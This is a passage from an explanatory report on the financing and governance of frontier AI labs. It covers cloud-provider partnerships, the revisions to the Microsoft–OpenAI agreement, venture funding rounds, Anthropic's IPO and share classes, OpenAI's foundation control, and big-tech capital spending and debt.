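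Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, which didn't allow them to elect directors. But a provider can have influence without votes. At least one partnership let the provider's executives consult with the lab's, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let it follow the board's discussions without voting. It gave up the seat in July 2024 but continued to receive information from OpenAI. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years, until 2023. How much the providers used their rights varied by partnership.

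### Exclusivity and spending obligations

An exclusivity clause can require a lab to get all its compute from one cloud provider, prevent other providers from offering the lab's models to their customers, or do both.

A parity clause is less strict. It allows the lab to sell its models elsewhere, but the provider must get equally good versions at least as early. At least one partnership effectively required this, so the lab couldn't launch a new model on its own service first or keep a better version for its direct customers. Such a clause removes one of the main ways a lab could persuade customers to buy from it directly instead of through the cloud provider.

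The providers' investments also came with minimum-spend commitments, so much of the invested money would return to the provider as sales. This is known as circular financing. The internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the investments and cloud contracts as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for a partnership. At least one provider had said publicly that the two were separate decisions made by separate teams.

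These commitments reduced the provider's risk. One provider wrote that if the lab failed to pay, it could resell the capacity it had built for the lab or use it for its own products. That assumption was reasonable while accelerators were scarce, but would be much weaker if demand for AI fell.

In return for these concessions, the labs received engineering help, access to the providers' business customers, and discounts that were in some cases much larger than advertised ones. The staff didn't know how these compared with discounts that other large customers had negotiated privately.

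The deals may also have left less compute for everyone else. In 2023, one provider wrote internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed accelerators for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding chips.

### What providers can see

All three providers develop AI models of their own, so information about a partner can help them compete with it. In more than one partnership, the provider had access to core technology such as models and training methods, and sometimes the right to use it in products. One provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models caught up. At least one could see the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on that output. At least one partnership also allowed employees to work inside the other company's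 teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for sharing technology.

Providers also learned about the labs' businesses. At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance information, and one provider saw weekly revenue trends. Knowing what infrastructure AI will need helps a provider plan its data centres. In a document quoted in the FTC staff's summary, one provider called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

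Cloud providers also get information from the marketplaces where businesses choose among models from many developers, such as Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure catalogue. The company that runs the marketplace can see which models are popular. At least one provider compared the use of its own models with that of other developers' models and made business decisions based on the results. Developers that sell through a marketplace can be exposed to this even if they have no partnership with its owner.

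The documents are good evidence that providers had this access and wanted to use it for their own models. They are much weaker evidence that the labs lost business as a result, which the staff didn't try to measure. The access matters for public oversight either way, because at least one provider got weekly updates on its partner, while the FTC needed compulsory orders to see one set of documents and had to redact much of what it published.

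### Joint chip design

Labs also help cloud providers design accelerators. Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, on future versions of Trainium, and OpenAI tested Microsoft's Maia chip with its own models. A lab can tell the designers which calculations slow its models down, so that the next version can handle them better. One participant estimated that such work had given the providers more performance per dollar.

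The provider gets a well-known customer and a better product to sell to everyone, while the lab gets chips that suit its models. At least one provider also wanted to make sure that a major lab wasn't training its models only on a competitor's chips.

### The cost of changing provider

If a lab with a minimum-spend commitment switches cloud providers, it has to keep paying the old one while it pays the new one. An exclusivity clause may prevent a lab from using a second provider. Providers may also charge an egress fee for moving data out of their cloud. A lab that hopes for more investment from its provider has a reason to stay even when its contract allows it to leave.

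Moving to another cloud also takes technical work. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to transfer its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The FTC staff found a December 2020 change to OpenAI's public code labelled "move to azure", and took it as a sign that the transfer was still going on 17 months after the agreement. This is thin evidence, because the change was to the code for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and OpenAI may have left its least important files until last.

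Changing the type of chip is harder than moving to another cloud with the same chips. A lab can copy a model's parameters anywhere, but the software that runs the chips is often specific to one manufacturer. NVIDIA's CUDA works only with NVIDIA chips, and Amazon's Neuron only with Amazon's. Engineers therefore have to rewrite the code that controls the chips directly. They also have to work out again how to divide the model among thousands of chips, because each type has its own memory size and connections. Then they have to check that the model still behaves properly, since different chips can round numbers slightly differently.

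If the engineers do this badly, the chips spend more time waiting. In the earlier example, the training run cost $67 million with the chips doing useful work at 40% of their peak speed. At 20%, the same run on the same chips at the same price would cost $134 million.

Frontier labs can afford to solve these problems. Anthropic's software already works with four companies' chips, which should make later moves easier. Some chips have also become easier to get. At the time of the study, labs could use Google's TPUs only through Google's cloud, but Anthropic's TPU lease gives it another way to get them. Switching costs are probably a bigger obstacle for a small developer that has written all its software for one type of chip.

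### How Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it invested its first $1 billion in July 2019. In 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI, and ranked the machine among the five most powerful publicly known. When the companies extended their partnership in January 2023, Microsoft said that its Azure cloud would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services, which let other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models. Later that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work itself.

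This exclusivity ended in stages, so press reports give different dates for its end. In January 2025, a few days after the FTC published its study, Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, which let OpenAI go to another provider if Microsoft declined to supply it.

Microsoft gave up that right on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. Microsoft (2025) announced that it held about 27% of the new company, worth about $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could now buy compute from anyone, but its API had to stay on Azure until it developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had developed AGI.

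The difference between buying and selling became important in February 2026, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, where each request contains everything the model needs and the server keeps no memory of it afterwards. Even stateless requests that came through Amazon would have to run on Azure.

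Exclusivity over sales ended on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can buy compute | Any provider, with a further $250 billion promised to Azure | Any provider, with Microsoft as "primary cloud partner" |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API mostly on Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but products normally launch first on Azure |
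| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | To 2032, and exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the experts verify AGI | Until 2030 regardless of AGI, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |

In October, OpenAI promised Microsoft that it would spend $250 billion on Azure. In April, it gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue, and it can no longer end its own payments to Microsoft early by reaching AGI. In return, Microsoft accepted a cap on those payments and gave OpenAI much more freedom to deal with other companies. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal*, OpenAI can now offer them rights comparable to Microsoft's.

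Under the October terms, Microsoft keeps rights to the design and parameters of OpenAI's models through 2032. It also keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the experts verify AGI, whichever comes first. The research rights extend to models that OpenAI builds only for its own use, so Microsoft could have a claim to systems unknown to the public and most regulators. The April announcement doesn't mention the research rights, so they may have changed.

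### Who depends on whom

The FTC study's description of labs as tied to their cloud partners is now partly out of date. Both labs buy from several providers, and OpenAI already had a deal with Google's cloud business before the April announcement (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). OpenAI is also free to sell its models on all three of the largest clouds. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that the April agreement allowed them to run on Amazon's Bedrock.

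The providers also need the labs. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the financial year that ended in June 2026, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai (陆, 2026). This was about twice the $11.9 billion that Microsoft had paid into OpenAI by then, out of a promised $13 billion. Microsoft's profit from OpenAI is lower than this revenue because it has to pay for the data centres that serve OpenAI. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June.

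The same article estimates that OpenAI provided about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Microsoft doesn't publish that percentage, and the estimate depends on a figure for one quarter. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), Microsoft said its AI business had reached an annual revenue rate of more than $37 billion by March 2026, up 123% in a year. Steady growth at that pace would give quarterly revenue of roughly $6 billion, $8 billion, $9 billion and $11 billion, or about $34 billion for the financial year. The $24.1 billion from OpenAI is about 70% of that.

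The share could be lower, because the $24.1 billion includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments as well as its purchases of cloud services, and Microsoft may not count all of it as AI revenue. But even if the correct figure were 50%, one customer would account for half of a business that Microsoft is spending heavily to expand. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, said he would be more optimistic about Microsoft's AI services if more of the $24.1 billion came from selling them rather than from revenue-share payments.

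Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, warns that partners who compete with it are also significant customers and might buy less than it expects. At the end of June, Microsoft had $678 billion in signed business contracts not yet recorded as revenue. The $250 billion OpenAI promised in October equals more than a third of that sum.

Microsoft has been trying to rely less on OpenAI. It has invested in two of OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, and in June 2026 it released seven models of its own. Amazon has invested in Anthropic since 2023, and in February 2026 it announced that it would also invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

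OpenAI still depends more on Microsoft than the reverse. OpenAI provided about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue for the year, which was more than $331 billion, while payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025. If the partnership broke down, Microsoft would lose a fast-growing source of sales and might have to find new customers for a lot of chips. OpenAI would lose computing power that it needs to train its models and answer its users, and would have to replace that power in a market where capacity is short.

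Using several providers protects a lab from a dispute with any one of them. It gives less protection against a shortage that affects them all, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply both OpenAI and Anthropic while building competing models. Microsoft has told shareholders that, while supply is tight, it may change its prices and how it divides capacity among customers.

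## Venture capital, share offerings and who holds the votes

Cloud providers are among the largest shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic, but much of the labs' money has come from donors, venture capital funds, larger investment funds and, since 2026, the stock market. Shares sold to investors normally carry votes, yet frontier labs have found ways to sell many shares without giving up control.

### How a venture fund works

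A venture capital fund buys shares in young private companies. Most of its money comes from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and wealthy families, who promise a fixed sum for about ten years. The firm that runs the fund usually picks its companies in the first three to five years, then spends the rest helping them grow and selling the shares. It commonly charges 2% of the fund a year and keeps 20% of the profit.

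Most start-ups fail or return very little. Suppose a $500 million fund puts $20 million into each of 25 companies. Fifteen fail completely, nine return $40 million each, and one returns $1 billion. Before fees, the fund ends with $1.36 billion, almost three times what it started with. Without the one big success, it would have $360 million, a loss of $140 million. So a venture fund can survive many failures, but it has to back some companies that could return many times its investment.

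Anthropic was the kind of success these funds hope for. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought roughly 8% of the company in its early days. FTX then went bankrupt, and its administrators sold shares from that stake in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If FTX had kept all its shares and later funding rounds had diluted them to 2% of the company, they would have been worth about $30 billion when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

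### How a funding round sets a valuation

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors at a negotiated price. Multiplying that price by the number of existing shares gives the pre-money valuation. Adding the new investment gives the post-money valuation, which usually appears in headlines.

- post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new investment
- new investors' share of the company = new investment ÷ post-money valuation

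When a company sells new shares, existing shareholders keep their shares but own a smaller part of the company, which is called dilution. For example, a start-up with 10 million shares might raise $10 million at a pre-money valuation of $40 million, and later $100 million at a pre-money valuation of $400 million.

| | At the start | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
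| Price of a new share | – | $4 | $32 |
| Founders | 10 million shares (100%) | 10 million (80%) | 10 million (64%) |
| First fund | – | 2.5 million (20%) | 2.5 million (16%) |
| Second investor | – | – | 3.125 million (20%) |

The first fund's stake has fallen from 20% to 16%, but it is now worth $80 million, eight times what the fund paid. The founders have also become richer, but if every share carries one vote, two more rounds of the same proportions would leave them with 41% of the votes, so the other shareholders could outvote them.

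A company's valuation is the price of its newest shares applied to all its shares, not an offer to buy the whole company. This method values every share equally, even though new investors often get extra rights, such as being repaid first if the company is sold cheaply.

### From donors to sovereign wealth funds

Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms, announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $15 billion across all its new funds. OpenAI raised eight times as much in a single round that closed two months later.

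| Lab and date | Amount | Post-money valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015–2019 | About $130 million | None | Donors |
| OpenAI, July 2019 | $1 billion | Undisclosed | Microsoft |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital, a venture firm, with Microsoft, NVIDIA, SoftBank and others |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
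| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, NVIDIA and SoftBank |
| Anthropic, May 2021 | $124 million | Undisclosed | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Anthropic, April 2022 | $580 million | Undisclosed | Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed, a venture firm |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity and Lightspeed |
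| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Investment funds, cloud providers and memory-chip makers |

Anthropic's early backers included Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, both large donors to work on the dangers of AI, who invested before the company had a product. Ordinary venture firms became more important from 2023, but the funding rounds soon grew too large for them to fill.

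Crossover funds, which buy shares in both private and listed companies, made up part of the difference. They include Coatue and some accounts managed by T. Rowe Price. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, contributed more to OpenAI than any venture firm did. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, also took part. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, co-led OpenAI's in March, according to Converge Digest. Some governments therefore have money in frontier labs that they have little power to regulate.

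Not all of the $122 billion in OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was guaranteed. Amazon, NVIDIA and SoftBank promised $110 billion of it, but $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) explains. About $3 billion came from individual clients of three large banks. OpenAI also expected exchange-traded funds run by ARK Invest to hold its shares (Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026)). Anyone with a brokerage account can buy these funds, so small savers could own a little of OpenAI before it had to publish accounts.

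Even OpenAI can't raise any sum it likes. In September 2026 it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected, and the round was still open on 1 December (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). By the start of November it had secured about $11 billion, with Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates in the lead (HedgeCo.Net, *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, 2026).

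### AI's share of venture investment

AI companies took almost two-thirds of the world's venture funding in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the data company Crunchbase reported in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). A year earlier the share was 46%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Hogged Q3 AI Venture Funding* (2025).

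The share is higher in the United States. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, reports that it was 82.7% of the $515.8 billion that investors put into American start-ups in the first nine months of 2026. As the title suggests, more money went into fewer companies. Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of American venture dollars in the first half of the year, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026).

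OpenAI's March round and Anthropic's May round, if counted in full, made up 37% of the $510 billion in venture funding raised worldwide across all industries in the first half of 2026 (Riley, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, 2026). Neither lab closed a round of that size in the third quarter, and global venture investment fell to $170.9 billion, by KPMG's count (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026).

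These totals are a poor guide to what venture funds are doing, because they usually include purchases by companies such as Amazon and NVIDIA. Without the largest AI rounds, the market looks much weaker. Dina reports that shares in start-ups that last raised money in 2021 sell at a 59.1% discount. Part of that discount reflects high prices in 2021, so AI isn't the only cause.

### Billion-dollar first rounds

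Investors have also put billions of dollars into new labs with no product, mainly because of who founded them. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had about ten employees when it raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Yann LeCun left Meta and raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs in March 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion.

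If the first two valuations include the new money, investors got between 17% and 23% of each company. Stakes of that size are ordinary for an early round, but the price was unusual, since a start-up normally sells such a stake for a few million dollars.

A billion dollars is enough to hire a strong team and test an idea, but not to match the leading labs' compute. Murati's $2 billion would have paid Anthropic's compute bill for about 19 days in the third quarter of 2026. These founders must therefore find a much cheaper method or later raise far more money from the same large investors and technology companies that fund their rivals.

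### The move to the stock market

In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company sells shares to the public and lists them on a stock exchange. This gives it access to far more investors and makes it easier for its employees to sell their shares. It must also publish regular accounts.

SpaceX went public in June 2026, after taking over the AI lab xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Investors can't buy shares in the lab alone, because SpaceX shares also cover the rocket and satellite businesses.

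Anthropic followed on 19 November. Two days earlier, it and existing investors had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Demand was strong enough to increase both the size and the price, and Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares at $83, worth about $81 billion, including 24 million from existing shareholders. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)).

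The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed that this took the offering to $93.5 billion, and that seven technology companies had bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Parekh reports that it had raised $141.1 billion in all its time as a private company. The new shares amounted to about 8% of the company, so existing shareholders gave up little of their ownership.

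OpenAI has postponed its own offering. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes now puts the listing in the first half of that year. If Amazon's conditional $35 billion has to wait for the listing, the delay postpones that money too.

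### How Chinese labs raise money

Chinese labs have much less access to this kind of money. By Dominguez's figures, venture funding outside the United States totaled about $182 billion in the first nine months of 2026, across all countries and industries.

DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, started with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng had co-founded. High-Flyer used AI to trade shares and had bought thousands of NVIDIA chips before DeepSeek existed. Its profits paid for DeepSeek's early models, so Liang didn't have to promise outside investors a return. In a 2024 interview, he said that restrictions on advanced chips were a bigger problem than money.

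Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay for their own AI models out of profits from shopping, games and advertising, much as Google and Meta do. They also back independent labs. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models.

Chinese local governments have invested in AI labs through state-backed funds. In March 2025, funds and companies belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu promised Z.ai a total of about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million). A shareholding may give officials information about a lab and some influence over where it creates jobs. But the Chinese government doesn't need shares to oversee companies, because it already has extensive legal powers over them.

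Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, well before any American frontier lab went public. Z.ai raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million, which together is 1% of what Anthropic kept from its offering. At the rate Z.ai was spending in the first half of 2025, the money it raised would last less than 11 months. Both companies listed early partly because few investors were willing to make larger private investments in them.

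### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from control rights such as votes and the power to choose directors.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
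| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |

Anthropic's co-founders can win any general shareholder vote if they agree. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company warned the public that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. If most of the founders can't agree, their special share follows the way the public voted. The special share disappears once the number of founders in the founders' company has been below three for 90 days.

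This control doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own. Lichtenberg estimates that they hold about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly 1.3% of the company per founder and 9% for all seven. An earlier report in The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, put the stake of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 2%, which was already among the smallest for a founder in that position in recent decades. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of these shares, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company between them and still in control of 50.1% of the general vote.

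The founders' vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. It can have five trustees, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and in November it had four:

- Neil Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve
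- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

The trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms, according to Zinner. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for preventing an AI disaster.

The trust could also lose its majority, because a committee of the board can reject its choice for one of its four seats and let employees decide, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by ifeng (2026). The same applies if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The founders choose three directors, so this seat could decide a split board, which is why Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The trust could still appoint three directors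 whom the founders dislike, which would constrain the founders but not give the trust control.

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, but their Class N shares give them no say in choosing the board.

### OpenAI and labs with a controlling owner

OpenAI's original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which has been a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group since the October 2025 reorganisation. The foundation initially held about 26% of OpenAI Group and can appoint and remove its directors. If investors deliver all of the $122 billion from the March 2026 round, that round alone will reduce the foundation's stake to about 22% without changing its power over the board.

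PitchBook (2026) considers Anthropic's arrangement simpler, because Anthropic is a single company. OpenAI has two boards, but they had almost the same members at the time of the reorganisation. People who sit on both have to supervise their own decisions.

The other leading labs belong to larger companies. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta but has more than half of its votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, through shares that carry extra votes. No trust or charity chooses the directors of these companies.

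### Does founder control protect the public?

Supporters of these structures argue that ordinary shareholders would push a lab to release models quickly and spend less on safety. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors legal protection when they make a costly safety decision, because they must consider the people affected by the company's conduct as well as its shareholders. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) accepts that the structure could protect long-term research, but objects that it leaves decisions about safety and acceptable use to a very small group.

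Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives the supporters some evidence. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and it accepted serious commercial harm rather than drop the demand. A company focused on the next quarter's sales would probably have dropped it. But Anthropic was still private when its management made that decision, so the decision is better evidence of the founders' intentions than of the trust's strength.

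The best-known test of a board's formal control came at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors had no vote, but Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, and nearly all employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but their decision didn't last because the people and money the company needed could go elsewhere. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they opposed its founders on something employees cared about.

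A company's legal purpose can also change. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, but it gave up that status the following year. Anthropic's trust has no expiry date, but the company can amend the trust's powers.

Critics are right that public shareholders have almost no say at Anthropic, but it is unclear whether giving them one would help the public. If each share had one vote, Amazon and Google would together have about 28% of the votes and would be the most powerful shareholders by far. Lichtenberg reports that the finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. This suggests that founder control needn't be bad for investors, although successful founders may find it easier to demand extra votes. The returns don't show whether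 such companies are safer.

Shareholders have one way to enforce Anthropic's public purpose: they can sue under Delaware law if directors fail to balance competing interests as the law requires. Investors in a private company need at least 2% of its shares to bring such a case, a stake worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. People outside the company who think an AI model has harmed them can't use this law unless they own shares.

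OpenAI's structure adds some public accountability because state attorneys general supervise charities. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before they let the 2025 reorganisation go ahead. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, and a foundation committee can stop the release of a model. Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of major governance changes. Both attorneys general answer to voters, unlike Anthropic's trustees, but they depend largely on what OpenAI tells them and have few staff who can judge a frontier model.

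## Corporate balance sheets, debt and finance from suppliers

Anthropic's share offering left it with about $117 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend more than that every two months on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. Most of the money comes from their older businesses: advertising at Alphabet and Meta, software at Microsoft, shopping at Amazon, and cloud services at all but Meta. In the third quarter of 2026, those businesses no longer brought in enough cash to cover the spending at three of the four companies, and debt is funding a growing share of it. Suppliers also lend to AI labs and buy their shares, which helps the labs keep buying from them.

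### Cash, profit and depreciation

Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's ordinary business brings in after it has paid its staff, suppliers and taxes. Subtracting capital expenditure gives free cash flow:

- free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

A company with positive free cash flow can repay debt or return money to shareholders. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

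Profit can rise while free cash flow falls, because accountants spread the cost of a long-lived asset over the years the company expects to use it, recording a yearly charge called depreciation. Alphabet generally spreads the cost of servers over six years and that of data centres over seven to 40. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment.

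If all of Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capital expenditure in that quarter followed the same split, servers would account for $33.4 billion and data centres for $18.0 billion. The servers would add $5.6 billion a year to depreciation, and the data centres would add $0.9 billion if they last 20 years. The $51.4 billion spent in three months would therefore reduce Alphabet's profit by only about $1.6 billion a quarter.

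These charges build up as each quarter's purchases add to earlier ones. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, up 49% from a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The size of the charge also depends on an estimate of how long AI chips will stay useful. If the servers in the example lasted three years instead of six, the annual charge would be $11.1 billion.

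### What four companies spent in 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' spending in the third quarter at just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year.

| US$ billion | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Change in a year | Forecast for 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | About 220 | −42.4 over 12 months |
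| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 195–205 | −9.1 in the quarter |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +30% | About 170 | Positive |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 135–145 | −2.1 in the quarter |
| Total | 210.2 | +84% | 720–740 | +62.4 over 12 months |

The companies' own statements support these figures, with small differences in what they count. Amazon's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on Amazon's call with investors, gives $75.9 billion, which would lower the total to about $207 billion. Not all of the money goes on AI. Amazon's forecast includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for about two-thirds of the third-quarter spending.

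Amazon has the largest gap between spending and operating cash flow. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the 12 months to September and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, so it spent about $5 for every $4 its operations brought in.

Alphabet's gap is smaller but growing. In the first nine months of 2026, its capital expenditure exceeded its operating cash flow by $4.8 billion. The third quarter alone looks worse, partly because Alphabet built up a stock of TPU systems to sell and paid a European Commission fine. But to meet its forecast for the year, Alphabet has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow stayed at the third quarter's $42.3 billion, the gap for the fourth quarter would be between $21 billion and $31 billion.

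Microsoft still brings in more cash than it spends, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. About 75% of its capital expenditure now goes on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. Chips start earning money sooner than new buildings, but Microsoft will also have to replace them sooner.

Together, the four companies still generated $62.4 billion more than they spent over 12 months, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027. Their operating cash flow would have to grow by about $270 billion that year just to stop free cash flow from falling further. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expects spending across the wider technology industry to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

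### Bonds, private credit and loans secured on chips

The simplest way for a large company to borrow is to sell bonds, which pay investors interest and return their money on a set date. The company can draw on income from its whole business to repay the debt, so Alphabet can pay its bondholders from search advertising revenue even if one of its data centres turns out to be useless.

Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, and bought no shares back. The sales raised more than four times the quarter's cash shortfall, so Alphabet appears to be raising money ahead of its spending in 2027. It has also promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, and has another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that have not yet begun.

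Private credit is lending by investment firms such as Apollo and Blackstone, which get much of their money from insurers and pension funds. These firms negotiate directly with the borrower, so the public usually learns less about the terms than it would from a bond sale. Campbell and Pau's *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* describes a funding venture in which Apollo and Blackstone joined the chip maker Broadcom to pay for a gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic.

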